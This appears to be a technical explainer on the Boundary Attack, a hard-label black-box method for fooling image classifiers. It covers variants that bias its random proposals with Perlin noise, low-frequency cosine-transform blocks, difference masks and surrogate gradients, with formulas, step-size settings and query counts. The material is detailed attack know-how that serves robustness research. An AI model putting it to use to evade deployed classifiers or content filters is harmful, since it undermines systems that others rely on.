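# Biased sampling in the Boundary Attack: low-frequency noise, region masks and surrogate gradients

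## The Boundary Attack and its random proposals

The Boundary Attack is a method for fooling an image classifier. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced it as the first attack to work on large neural networks and natural photographs using only the predicted label. The attacker starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, moves it towards a chosen original in small random steps, and keeps only the steps that leave it misclassified. The method is simple and reliable but slow, because most random steps bring little or no progress. Several later variants speed it up by drawing the steps from a biased distribution that favours smooth patterns, certain regions of the picture, or directions derived from another model.

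The picture at the end of such a walk is an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng et al., 2021) shows two photographs of a bagel that look the same to a person, but a neural network labels the second one a piano. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "piano". This is harder, especially when there are many classes.

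Attacks also differ in what the attacker can observe. An attacker with full access to a model can compute gradients, which give the direction in pixel space that changes the model's output fastest. Without that access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) divides these black-box attacks into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence values, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. Decision-based attacks are also called "hard-label" attacks, and their setting has not changed since 2017. In *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker still gets only the top-ranked label. One query means one image submitted and one label returned.

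A label is a meagre reply. As Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, point out, it typically changes only when the image crosses or nears a decision boundary, the surface that separates one class from another, so the search has to stay close to that surface. With distance measured in the usual way, their statement of the attacker's problem becomes

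$$\min_{x_{adv}} \|x_{adv} - x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(x_{adv}) = 1,$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\Phi$ equals 1 when the label meets the attacker's goal (any wrong label, or the target label) and 0 otherwise. The double bars stand for the L2 distance: subtract one image from the other value by value, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

### One iteration

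Brendel and colleagues start from an image that is already adversarial and move towards the original, whereas most attacks start at the original and move away until the label changes. For an untargeted attack, they fill an image with uniform random pixel values and draw again if the model gives it the original's label. For a targeted attack, they take any image that the model assigns to the target class. Either starting image counts as adversarial because it meets the attack's criterion, although it looks nothing like the original. Let $D$ be the distance from the current image to the original. One iteration then runs as follows.

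1. Draw one random number for every colour value of every pixel, each independently from the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Together these numbers form a direction in image space, and no direction is more likely than another.
2. Rescale the draw to the length $\delta D$, where $\delta$ is a small fraction, and clip it so that all pixel values remain valid.
3. Add it to the current image and project the result onto the sphere of radius $D$ around the original. The net effect is a sideways move that leaves the distance unchanged, the orthogonal step.
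4. Move a small distance $\epsilon D$ straight towards the original. This is the source step.
5. Ask the model for a label. If the new image still meets the criterion, it becomes the current image. If not, throw it away and draw again from the old one.

The Boundary Attack uses rejection sampling. It draws a candidate image from a proposal distribution, tests it, and keeps or discards it. It keeps a candidate only if it is adversarial and no further from the original image than the current one, so the attacker can stop at any time and have a valid result. The criterion for being adversarial can be any yes-or-no function of the model's output.

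The original attack uses two queries per iteration, one after the orthogonal step and one after the source step, as *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) notes. The extra query is used to adjust the two step sizes. If the boundary were a flat plane through the current image, half of all sideways directions would lead to its adversarial side. A success rate near 50% for the orthogonal step therefore suggests that the steps are short enough for the boundary to be roughly flat at that scale. The attacker shortens $\delta$ when the rate falls well below 50% and lengthens it when the rate is close to 50% or above. Similarly, the attacker reduces $\epsilon$ when the success rate of the source step is too low and increases it when that rate is too high. Close to the original, only very small source steps still succeed, and the attack has converged when $\epsilon$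 approaches zero. In Foolbox, the library that contains the reference implementation, both fractions start at 0.01, each adjustment multiplies or divides by 1.5, and the walk ends after 25,000 steps or once $\epsilon$ drops below $10^{-7}$.

This rule suits long runs better than short ones. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) found in *Guessing Smart* that with fewer than 15,000 queries, the success statistics were so noisy that adjusting by them did harm. They instead start with $\delta$ at 0.05 and $\epsilon$ at 0.002, shrink both as consecutive failures accumulate, and restore the starting values after a success or 50 consecutive failures. Their scheme makes quick progress at first but wastes queries after about 10,000, because it keeps returning to steps that are too large. Two studies that report figures for "the Boundary Attack" can therefore have run noticeably different random walks.

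### The price in queries

Given enough queries, the attack finds perturbations about as small as those of attacks with full access to the network. Brendel and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The median squared L2 distance, divided by the number of dimensions, was $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for Carlini–Wagner and $7.5 \times 10^{-8}$ for DeepFool, both gradient-based attacks. But the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image, averaged over 20 images, while DeepFool needed 7 forward passes through the network and 37 gradient computations.

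An attacker who wants an inconspicuous change rather than the smallest possible one can stop much sooner. In one targeted run, the walk started from a photo of a dalmatian and moved towards one of a cat. After around 10,000 queries, people would see a cat with no trace of the dog, but the network still classified the image as a dalmatian. Even 10,000 queries is a lot against a service that limits how many a caller can make, and NIST names the number of queries as the main difficulty of black-box attacks.

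The usual measure of an attack, the share of images on which it succeeds, is nearly useless here because the Boundary Attack starts from an image that is already adversarial. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) therefore evaluates attacks of this type on both distance and number of queries. Each run produces a curve of distance falling as queries accumulate, which can be reduced to a single number in two ways.

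One way to measure the attack's query efficiency is to fix a distance and count the queries needed to reach it. Guo and colleagues count a run as successful once the mean squared error per colour value falls below 0.001. Their images have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in all, so this threshold corresponds to an L2 distance of $\sqrt{0.001 \times 150{,}528} \approx 12.27$. Among successful runs, the unbiased, untargeted attack needed a median of 4,020 queries.

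The other way to compare attacks is to fix the number of queries and measure the distance reached. Brunner and colleagues entered a competition that allowed 1,000 queries per image and ranked attacks by median L2 distance. In a targeted attack on 64 × 64 images, the unbiased walk ended at a distance of 20.2. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, also measures the distance that decision-based attacks reach at different numbers of queries.

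Converting a difference in distance into a saving in queries, or the reverse, requires the whole curve of distance against queries. In a hypothetical example, attack A has reached distance 10 after 1,000 queries and attack B has reached distance 12. If B's curve is steep at that point, B may reach 10 after 1,100 queries, so A has saved 9%. If the curve is flat there, B may need 5,000 queries, so A has saved 80%, even though the gap in distance at 1,000 queries is the same.

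Some studies fix both a distance and a query budget, then report the share of runs that end below that distance within the budget. Brunner and colleagues use an L2 limit of 25.89 on ImageNet, where the unbiased targeted attack succeeds in 3% of runs at 1,000 queries and 33% at 15,000. Yuan and colleagues use budgets from 500 to 5,000 queries, but limit the largest change to any single value instead of the L2 distance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a success rate at one chosen limit may misrepresent an attack, and plots success against both perturbation size and number of queries.

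Even figures of the same type are rarely comparable across papers. Brunner and colleagues' limit of 25.89 is about twice the limit of 12.27, but it applies to larger images, of 299 × 299 pixels. Spread over all colour values, the two limits allow root-mean-square changes of 0.05 and 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The laxer limit still goes with the poorer result, presumably in large part because that attack is targeted. Starting points also matter. Brunner and colleagues begin from the target-class image nearest to the original, and suspect that this, or their step sizes, explains why their unbiased baseline does better than in earlier work. The most useful comparisons are therefore within one study, where the biased and unbiased walks share images, starting points and limits.

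### Why independent noise suits images badly

Brendel and colleagues wrote that "the efficiency of the algorithm crucially depends on the proposal distribution". They expected the best distribution to vary with the kind of data and the model under attack, and called it surprising that plain Gaussian noise worked at all. They proposed two improvements: learning a distribution for a given model, and using recent successes and failures to guide the next proposal. The original attack does neither, since it uses past answers to adjust the length of its steps but not their direction. This is the core of Xu and colleagues' complaint that the attack relies almost entirely on random sampling and neglects what earlier queries revealed.

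Random proposals are inefficient partly because the space has so many dimensions. An orthogonal step needs to gain depth, meaning distance from the boundary on the adversarial side, because the source step that follows uses depth up. The depth gained equals the length of the step times its alignment, the cosine of the angle between the proposal and the boundary normal (the direction at right angles to the boundary). In a space of $n$ dimensions, a uniformly random direction has a typical alignment of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with any fixed direction. For $n = 150{,}528$, that is about 1/388. A sideways step of 1% of the distance to the original therefore gains a depth of roughly 1/39,000 of that distance when it goes the right way. The familiar 50% success rate is a poor measure of progress, because half the orthogonal steps stay adversarial but hardly any gain enough depth for a source step of useful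 size.

High dimension would matter less if the random directions resembled the patterns to which classifiers respond, but independent noise is unlikely to. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, whereas noise drawn separately for each pixel looks like television static. Averaging this noise over a block of 8 × 8 pixels reduces it to an eighth of its strength at a single pixel, because positive and negative values largely cancel. The same averaging barely weakens a smooth patch of equal strength. If a classifier relies on broad shapes and shades, independent noise therefore barely changes those features.

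Brunner and colleagues also argue that independent noise produces images unlike any natural photograph, which can therefore be detected and filtered. This only partly supports biased sampling. Filtering out the noise explains why the attack struggles against a model with a filter in front, but an adversarial perturbation does not need to look natural to fool an unprotected model. Whether such a model is more sensitive to smooth changes than to rough ones has to be tested by experiment.

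Brunner and colleagues turn the observation into a general method. They keep the starting point, the projection, the source step and the test, and change only the random draw, so that directions the attacker believes to be promising come up more often. This belief, called a prior or bias, can take the form of Perlin noise, low frequencies of the cosine transform, a mask over image regions, or the gradient of a surrogate model that the attacker owns. The attacker still uses the target model's label to decide which proposals to keep.

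This division of labour limits the damage from a wrong belief. A transfer attack computes an adversarial example on a surrogate and submits it to the real target, and it can fail completely if the two models' boundaries differ too much. In a biased walk, a misleading surrogate slows the attack by causing more rejected proposals. This protection depends on the bias leaving every direction possible, however unlikely. Brunner and colleagues design their surrogate bias so that the samples still cover the rest of the space. Guo and colleagues rule out high frequencies altogether, and a walk restricted this way can reach a point where no allowed direction leads closer to the original.

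## Low-frequency proposals: Perlin noise and the cosine transform

The frequency of a pattern in an image is the number of times it repeats across the picture. Suppose a photograph 224 pixels wide shows a picket fence under the sky. The sky fades from light on the left to dark on the right, which is a low frequency. The fence alternates between slats and gaps, each four pixels wide, so it repeats 28 times. The highest possible frequency is 112 repeats, which occurs when single columns of white and black pixels alternate.

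Every image is a sum of waves like these, with different frequencies, angles and strengths. In *A Survey of Procedural Noise Functions*, Lagae, Lefebvre and colleagues compare this to a musical chord, in which several notes sound at once. The Boundary Attack's independent Gaussian draw is white noise, which contains all frequencies in equal strength. But an image has far more fine waves than coarse ones. Describing a single colour channel of a 224 × 224 image takes 50,176 waves, and only 784 of them, or 1 in 64, lie in the lowest eighth of frequencies along both axes. White noise therefore puts about 98% of its energy into finer patterns.

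In 2018, two groups independently proposed shifting the noise's energy towards coarse patterns. Brunner and colleagues used Perlin noise, and Guo and colleagues used the cosine transform. Guo and colleagues expected classifiers to be most sensitive to coarse patterns because these carry most of the recognisable content in photographs.

### Perlin noise

Perlin noise comes from computer graphics. *An Image Synthesizer* (Perlin, 1985) described it as a building block for textures such as marble, clouds and fire. It is a function that assigns a number to each point in space, and its output looks like smooth blotches of light and dark. Perlin wanted the blotches to have the same character in every place and direction, and to fall within a narrow range of sizes. The 1985 construction, the simplest of several Perlin had developed, meets the requirements on size and direction only approximately.

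That construction works in three dimensions, but an image needs only two. Mount and Eastman, in *Procedural Generation*, build the two-dimensional version in these steps:

1. Lay a lattice of square cells over the image, with many pixels in each cell.
2. Give each lattice point a random gradient, an arrow pointing in the direction in which the noise rises fastest there.
3. For each pixel, find the four corners of its cell. At each corner, take the dot product of the gradient and the vector from the corner to the pixel. The result is positive if the pixel lies uphill from the corner and negative if it lies downhill.
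4. Take a weighted average of the four results, with more weight on the nearer corners.

Let $u$ and $v$ be the pixel's horizontal and vertical position within its cell, each between 0 and 1, and let $g_{00}$, $g_{10}$, $g_{01}$ and $g_{11}$ be the gradients at the four corners. The noise value is then

$$\begin{aligned} p = {} & (1-s(u))(1-s(v))\; g_{00}\cdot(u,\,v) + s(u)(1-s(v))\; g_{10}\cdot(u-1,\,v) \\ & + (1-s(u))\,s(v)\; g_{01}\cdot(u,\,v-1) + s(u)\,s(v)\; g_{11}\cdot(u-1,\,v-1), \end{aligned}$$

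with the fade function $s(t) = 6t^5 - 15t^4 + 10t^3$. This function rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends, so neighbouring cells join smoothly. A quarter of the way across a cell, $s$ is only about 0.10, and the two corners on the near side still have 90% of the weight. Perlin first used the simpler curve $3t^2 - 2t^3$, but its second derivative is not zero at the ends.

Perlin noise uses gradients because smoothing random brightness values directly would make the square cells visible, as Mount and Eastman explain. A gradient makes the noise rise on one side of a lattice point and fall on the other, with a value of zero at the point itself.

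Programs usually look up the gradients in tables. Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, write the gradient at lattice point $(i, j)$ as

$$g_{ij} = V\big[\,Q[\,Q[i] + j\,]\,\big],$$

where $V$ is a list of gradients and $Q$ is a permutation vector, a list of whole numbers in shuffled order. If $Q[3]$ is 120, for example, the lookup for point (3, 7) goes to $Q[127]$. If that entry is 42, the point receives gradient number 42. Perlin's 1985 paper calls only for a hash function, which turns coordinates into random-looking numbers. The code in Perlin's later chapter *Noise Hardware* uses a permutation vector of 256 entries.

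Brunner and colleagues reshuffle the vector's 256 entries at each call because an attacker needs a new pattern for every proposal. A graphics program keeps the vector fixed so that a textured object, such as a marble vase, looks the same in every frame.

The attacker must also choose how coarse the pattern is. Brunner and colleagues set the frequency parameter to 5 for 64 × 64 pixel images and to 20 for 299 × 299 pixel images. If the parameter counts lattice cells along each side, as it usually does, a cell is about 13 pixels wide in the small images and 15 in the large ones.

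Perlin noise can be less smooth than this, because graphics programs often add fine detail with further copies of the noise, called octaves, at two, four and eight times the original frequency. Co and colleagues use up to four octaves and then pass the result through a sine function, which produces many sharp bands. Their attack searches for one pattern that fools a model on many images, and does not use a random walk.

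In the biased walk, the Perlin pattern $s$ replaces the Gaussian draw. Let $p$ be the current perturbation, meaning the current image minus the original, and let $D$ be its length. The attacker removes the part of $s$ that points along $p$, then rescales the rest to the length of the orthogonal step:

$$\eta = s - \frac{s \cdot p}{D^2}\,p, \qquad \eta \leftarrow \delta D\,\frac{\eta}{\|\eta\|}.$$

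Because of the rescaling, only the pattern's shape matters, not its contrast. Brunner and colleagues define the pattern in two dimensions, with one number per pixel instead of three. Using the same pattern for all three colour channels would only lighten and darken the picture, while three separate patterns would also change its colours.

### Low frequencies of the cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, converts an image into a list of coefficients that give the strengths of a fixed set of cosine waves. For one colour channel $X$ of $d \times d$ pixels, the coefficients are

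$$V_{a,b} = N_a N_b \sum_{x,\,y=0}^{d-1} X_{x,y}\, \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi a\,(2x+1)}{2d}\right) \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi b\,(2y+1)}{2d}\right),$$

where the sum runs over all pixels $(x, y)$, and the indices $a$ and $b$ run from 0 to $d-1$. The constants are $N_0 = \sqrt{1/d}$ and $N_k = \sqrt{2/d}$ for every other index $k$. Each index counts half-cycles along one axis of the image. The coefficient $V_{0,0}$ thus measures the overall brightness of the channel, and $V_{0,1}$ measures a single fade from one side to the other. If the coefficients form a square table, the coarse waves are at the top left and the finest at the bottom right.

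The inverse transform adds up the same waves, each multiplied by its coefficient, and recovers the image exactly. With these constants, the coefficients have the same L2 norm as the pixels. Independent Gaussian coefficients of equal variance therefore produce independent Gaussian pixels. An attacker who draws all the coefficients this way gets the same white noise as the original Boundary Attack.

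Guo and colleagues' low-frequency Boundary Attack (LF-BA) draws only some of them. The frequency ratio $r$ is the share of frequencies that the attacker keeps along each axis. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and $r = 1/8$, one draw works as follows:

1. Start with a 224 × 224 table of zeros.
2. Fill the 28 × 28 block at the top left with 784 independent Gaussian numbers, and leave the other 49,392 entries at zero.
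3. Apply the inverse transform to obtain a smooth pattern of 224 × 224 pixels.
4. Repeat for the other two colour channels, with new random numbers.

The proposal then depends on 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 random numbers, compared with 150,528 for the unbiased draw. The finest wave along either axis has index 27, so it completes 13.5 cycles across the image, or one every 16.6 pixels. Smaller ratios give broader patterns:

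| Frequency ratio $r$ | Block per channel | Random numbers per proposal | Finest wave along an axis (pixels per cycle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unbiased) | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 2.0 |
| 1/4 | 56 × 56 | 9,408 | 8.1 |
| 1/8 | 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 16.6 |
| 1/16 | 14 × 14 | 588 | 34.5 |
| 1/32 | 7 × 7 | 147 | 74.7 |

LF-BA also changes the step rule. Guo and colleagues fix $\delta$ at 0.2 and adjust only $\epsilon$, which starts at 0.01. They found that a large, constant orthogonal step made the walk converge faster. Fixing $\delta$ also removes the query after the orthogonal step, so each iteration takes one query instead of two. Comparing LF-BA with the original attack therefore measures the combined effect of the new step rule and the smooth noise.

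### Choosing the frequency ratio for each image

Guo and colleagues expected the best frequency range to differ between images, so LF-BA chooses $r$ separately for each image using Hyperband, an algorithm that tries several settings in parallel and gradually drops the worst. LF-BA starts several runs of the walk for each of the ratios 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. After every 500 iterations, it stops the less successful half of the runs, until only one ratio remains. The walk then continues with that ratio until it has used up the query budget (30,000 in their experiments).

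In tests that used the same fixed ratio for every image, larger ratios made the average error fall quickly for about 2,500 iterations and then stall. With smaller ratios, the error fell more slowly but eventually became low. This is surprising, since a smaller block should be faster to search but run out of improvements sooner. The fixed step length may be part of the reason. A long sideways step brings a net gain only if it is reasonably well aligned with the boundary normal, and good alignment is rarer in a larger block. Choosing $r$ by Hyperband gave both a fast start and continued progress.

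The selection uses extra queries because every parallel run needs its own. Even with one run per ratio, 500 iterations of each would use 2,000 queries before the first cut, and the two remaining runs would use another 1,000 before the second. Yet Guo and colleagues report a median of 1,128 queries for a successful attack, so either most attacks succeed before the first cut or they count queries differently. They do not state how many runs they start, or whether the 500 iterations and the reported totals refer to one run or to all runs combined.

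### What the smooth proposals can and cannot reach

The DCT block has a sharp upper frequency limit. At $r = 1/8$, a wave with index 27 along one axis is as likely as any other in the block, but a wave with index 28 never occurs. The energy of Perlin noise peaks at a frequency set by the cell size and falls off gradually on both sides, so every pattern keeps some fine detail. Lagae and colleagues call Perlin noise "only weakly band-pass" because its energy spreads well beyond the intended range.

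At the lowest frequencies, the order is reversed. According to *Noise Hardware*, Perlin noise has very little energy in either large shapes or small details, so a Perlin proposal barely changes the brightness of the whole image. The DCT block includes such a change, but only as one of 784 waves per channel. Three-quarters of these waves are in the upper half of the block's frequency range along at least one axis, so a typical DCT proposal also consists mainly of patterns not far below the frequency limit.

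Perlin noise and the DCT cover similar frequencies at the settings Brunner and colleagues chose. Perlin noise has roughly half a cycle to one cycle per cell, so 20 cells give about 10 to 20 cycles across a 299-pixel image. A DCT block at $r = 1/8$ would extend to about 18 cycles on the same image. This fits their finding that the two performed about equally well on ImageNet.

Both methods also treat directions unequally. Perlin noise is visibly aligned with the horizontal and vertical axes, which Lagae and colleagues consider a defect. The DCT block is square, so it extends further along the diagonal than along either axis. At $r = 1/8$, it includes a crossed pattern with index 27 along both axes but excludes plain stripes with index 28, even though the stripes have a lower overall frequency.

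The sharp limit has a further consequence for the walk as a whole. Let $p_0$ be the perturbation at the start and $p_t$ the perturbation after $t$ accepted steps. An orthogonal step adds some smooth noise and rescales the result, and a source step only rescales it. Apart from the clipping of pixel values, the perturbation therefore always has the form

$$p_t = c_t\,p_0 + v_t,$$

where $c_t$ is a single number and $v_t$ is a sum of low-frequency proposals. Any high-frequency detail in $p_t$ is a fainter copy of the detail in the starting perturbation. The walk can fade this detail out, but it cannot reshape it to suit the classifier. With $\delta = 0.2$, each accepted orthogonal step reduces $c_t$ by about 2% on average, and the source step reduces it further. In an untargeted attack, the grain of the random starting image thus gradually gives way to smooth patches.

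This matters only if some images need fine detail to fool the classifier with a small change. Guo and colleagues tested this by restricting the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack to the same DCT blocks. At $r = 1/8$ the attack still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared error was 2.5 times as large as without the restriction. It succeeded on 95.5% of images at $r = 1/16$ and on only 56% at $r = 1/32$, where the block has 147 dimensions. A block that small is too restrictive for many images even when the attacker can follow gradients, which is a good reason not to fix $r$ at the smallest value.

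A fixed lattice limits the patterns that Perlin noise can produce, even though the noise has no hard frequency cutoff. The formula for the noise is linear in the gradients, so if the lattice doesn't move between draws, every pattern is a weighted sum of the same building blocks, two for each lattice point. A lattice of 20 × 20 cells has 21 × 21 = 441 points and so 882 building blocks, while one channel of the image has 89,401 pixels. Reshuffling the permutation vector changes the weights but adds no new blocks. Fine detail appears only as part of a coarse blotch, so no combination of proposals can produce, for example, a checkerboard of single pixels. An attacker could loosen this limit by shifting the lattice or changing the cell size between draws, or by mixing in a little white noise, which would make every direction possible.

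The attacker can also obtain smooth proposals by enlarging a small noise image. For example, the attacker draws 28 × 28 random values for each colour channel and stretches them to 224 × 224 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which makes each new pixel a weighted average of the four nearest values in the small image. This takes as many random numbers as the DCT block at $r = 1/8$, 2,352, but needs no transform. Because the method interpolates brightness values instead of gradients, it can lighten or darken the whole picture, which a Perlin proposal hardly does. The enlarged noise also contains some high frequencies, because the slope of the brightness changes abruptly wherever the interpolation moves from one set of four values to the next. As with a fixed Perlin lattice, the coarse pattern determines these high frequencies, so the walk cannot adjust them separately.

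## Proposals shaped by image regions and by a surrogate model

The distribution of smooth noise doesn't depend on the current image. Brunner and colleagues add two biases that do. One gives more weight to pixels that are still far from the original, and the other tilts the proposal towards a gradient from a model the attacker owns. Together with Perlin noise, these biases make up their biased Boundary Attack (BBA).

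### The difference mask

A targeted attack gradually turns a picture of the target class into the original picture. If both pictures show an animal on a lawn, the grass already matches fairly well and most of the difference lies in the animals. The original Boundary Attack still disturbs all pixels about equally. Brunner and colleagues consider this wasteful, because a later step will have to undo any change to the grass. They prefer large changes where the pictures differ and small ones where they agree.

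Let $p$ again be the current perturbation, the current image $x_{adv}$ minus the original $x$. The mask and the masked proposal are

$$M = |x_{adv} - x| = |p|, \qquad \eta \leftarrow M \odot \eta, \qquad \eta \leftarrow \frac{\eta}{\|\eta\|},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication value by value. The final rescaling ensures that the mask affects where the proposal acts but not its overall size. The attacker recomputes $M$ at every step. This costs no queries, because the attacker has both images.

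Four grey pixels are enough to show the effect:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 40 | 90 | 200 | 150 |
| Current adversarial image | 100 | 110 | 200 | 130 |
| Perturbation $p$ | 60 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Mask $M$ | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Random draw, orthogonal to $p$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Draw times mask | 60 | −20 | 0 | 40 |
| Rescaled to the length of the draw | 2.12 | −0.71 | 0 | 1.41 |

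Pixel 1 differs most from the original, and its share of the proposal's squared length rises from 14% to 64%. Pixel 4 had the largest random number, but its share falls from 57% to 29%. Pixel 3 already equals the original and does not move.

The masked proposal is no longer orthogonal to $p$, so the attacker has to project it back onto the sphere around the original. This correction is large with four pixels but tiny in a full-size image, because there the masked proposal and $p$ are already almost orthogonal. If the values of $p$ follow a bell-shaped distribution, the typical cosine between them is about 1/224 for 150,528 values.

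The mask also scales the noise to the size of the existing perturbation, whereas an unmasked proposal adds noise of about the same strength everywhere. With the mask and Gaussian noise, each value $p_i$ of the perturbation changes by roughly $\delta\,|p_i|\,\xi_i$, where $\xi_i$ is a standard Gaussian number. At BBA's starting value of $\delta = 0.05$, a typical proposal changes each value by about 5% of its own size. A value of zero stays at zero, and a change of sign would take a random number 20 standard deviations from the mean. In practice, a walk that uses only the mask can strengthen or weaken parts of the starting perturbation but cannot reverse them, so a pixel that starts brighter than in the original image will not end up darker.

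This restriction limits how small the perturbation can become. Suppose the boundary is flat and the starting perturbation has the right sign at pixels that account for half of the boundary normal's squared length. The smallest reachable perturbation is then $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times as long as the smallest one overall. Short runs usually end with perturbations well above either value, so the limit probably matters only when the attacker can make many queries.

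Masking can also make Perlin noise less smooth. In a targeted attack, the mask is the difference between two photographs, so it is fairly smooth except at edges. An untargeted attack starts from random pixel values, which make the mask rough. Multiplying a smooth pattern by this rough mask turns between a quarter and a third of the pattern's energy into pixel-level random noise. Brunner and colleagues tested the mask only in targeted attacks, where this problem is smaller.

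Brunner and colleagues' reason for the mask also assumes that the classifier hardly responds to the grass. An orthogonal step leaves the total distance unchanged wherever it acts, so changing the grass is a disadvantage only if this assumption holds. It is plausible in a targeted attack, since the region where the pictures differ usually contains the target object. They call the idea an intuition and the mask a proof of concept. They also suggest masks that concentrate on the most salient features of the target class, but did not test any.

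### The same variance in Customized Adversarial Boundary

Shi, Han and Tian, in *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, arrived at the same weighting by a different argument. Their attack, Customized Adversarial Boundary (CAB), usually starts from an adversarial example that a gradient-based attack has produced on a surrogate model. It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the current perturbation $p$.
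2. Draw a Gaussian number for each value of the image, with variance $p_i^2$. The mean is zero unless earlier proposals from the same position have failed. In that case, the mean is minus the average of the failed draws.
3. Rescale the draw to the length of the orthogonal step and add a source step towards the original.
4. Cancel the change everywhere except at the 20% of pixels where the current perturbation is largest.
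5. Query the model. After a success, move to the new image, clear the list of failed draws and multiply both step sizes by 0.99. After a failure, add the draw to the list.

The variance in step 2 is the difference mask in another form. If $\xi$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, multiplying it by the mask gives $|p_i|\,\xi_i$ in each position, with covariance matrix

$$\operatorname{Cov}(M \odot \xi) = \operatorname{diag}(p_1^2, \dots, p_n^2).$$

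CAB draws from this same distribution when its mean is zero. Both methods then rescale the draw, so their directions also have the same distribution. Shi and colleagues cite BBA for its Perlin noise and test the version that uses a surrogate model, but they do not mention its mask and even count BBA among the methods whose sampling ignores the current perturbation. When BBA applies the mask to Perlin noise, neighbouring pixels still tend to change together, whereas CAB draws each value independently, so its patterns are rougher.

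CAB's own additions are the hard mask of step 4 and the shifted mean of step 2. If the values of $p$ follow a bell-shaped distribution, the top 20% receive 20% of the squared length of an unbiased proposal, about 65% under the variance rule, and 100% with the hard mask. The mask also cancels the source step at all other pixels, so their noise stays unchanged until the largest values have shrunk enough for those pixels to enter the top 20%.

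The shifted mean uses failed draws, which the original attack discards. If the boundary is roughly flat and a sideways step has crossed it, the opposite step leads away from it. After one failure, the new mean is the failed draw reversed, and it is about as long as the fresh noise added to it. But each failed draw already includes the shift used to make it, so earlier draws partly cancel out of the average. After a second failure in a row, the first has dropped out. After a dozen, the shift is only about a sixth as long as the fresh noise, so the correction fades when the walk is stuck.

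*Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2021) objects to adjusting the variance mainly because variance has no sign. A large variance makes a pixel change a lot, but the pixel is as likely to become lighter as darker. Their attack leaves the variance equal everywhere and keeps a running mean, which moves 1% of the way towards each successful draw or the reverse of each failed one. On ResNet-50, the average L2 distance after 20,000 queries was 6.95 when the mean used only failures, 7.47 when it used only successes and 6.20 when it used both. Fewer than 30% of queries succeeded, and Li and colleagues say this is why the failures were more useful.

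### Does the variance rule minimise the perturbation?

Shi and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that CAB's variance rule gives the greatest expected reduction in the perturbation. Let $\beta$ be the proposal rescaled to length 1, let $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ be absolute step lengths here, and let $\alpha = 1 - \epsilon/D$. The squared length of the new perturbation is

$$\|\alpha p + \delta\beta\|^2 = \alpha^2 D^2 + 2\alpha\delta\,(p\cdot\beta) + \delta^2.$$

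Only the inner product $p\cdot\beta$ depends on the random draw. It is most negative when $\beta$ points opposite to $p$, which makes the squared components of $\beta$ proportional to $p_i^2$. A Gaussian draw with standard deviations $\sigma_i$ has expected squared components proportional to $\sigma_i^2$, so the paper sets $\sigma_i$ proportional to $|p_i|$. Its text also describes the variance as proportional to $|p_i|$, but the algorithm uses $p_i^2$ as the variance, which matches the derivation.

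The argument matches the sizes of the components but not their signs, and a draw that points opposite to $p$ needs both. With zero-mean noise, the inner product is zero on average, and its expected square is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p\cdot\eta)^2\big] = \sum_i p_i^2\,\sigma_i^2.$$

If the total variance is fixed at 1, this sum is a weighted average of the $p_i^2$, with the variances as weights, so it is largest when all the variance is on the largest $p_i^2$. The paper's example has two pixels with $p = (3, 1)$. Equal variances give an expected square of 5, CAB's rule gives 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, and putting all the variance on the first pixel gives 9. CAB's rule is therefore better than equal variances but not optimal. The optimum would change only one pixel value, which is a poor way to search for an adversarial direction.

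The inner product is also the wrong quantity to maximise, because with the projection that Brendel and colleagues use, all the reduction in the perturbation's length comes from the source step, whatever the variances are. CAB's published algorithm does not include this projection, but the attack seems to need it. If its starting step sizes are fractions of the current distance, as in the original attack, a sideways step of 0.1 without projection lengthens the perturbation by about 0.5%, while the source step of 0.003 shortens it by only 0.3%.

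Even without the projection, random draws would almost never shorten the perturbation. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, proved that for zero-mean Gaussian noise, this chance falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Their theorem requires a positive variance at every pixel, which CAB's rule violates wherever $p_i = 0$, but a direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. A step of 5% of the distance to the original image shortens the perturbation only if its cosine with the direction to that image exceeds 1/40. In an image of 150,528 values, the typical cosine is 1/388 for unbiased noise and about 1/224 under CAB's rule. An attacker can instead compute this direction by subtracting the current image from the original. Dong and colleagues add it to every proposal as a fixed term, much like the source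 step.

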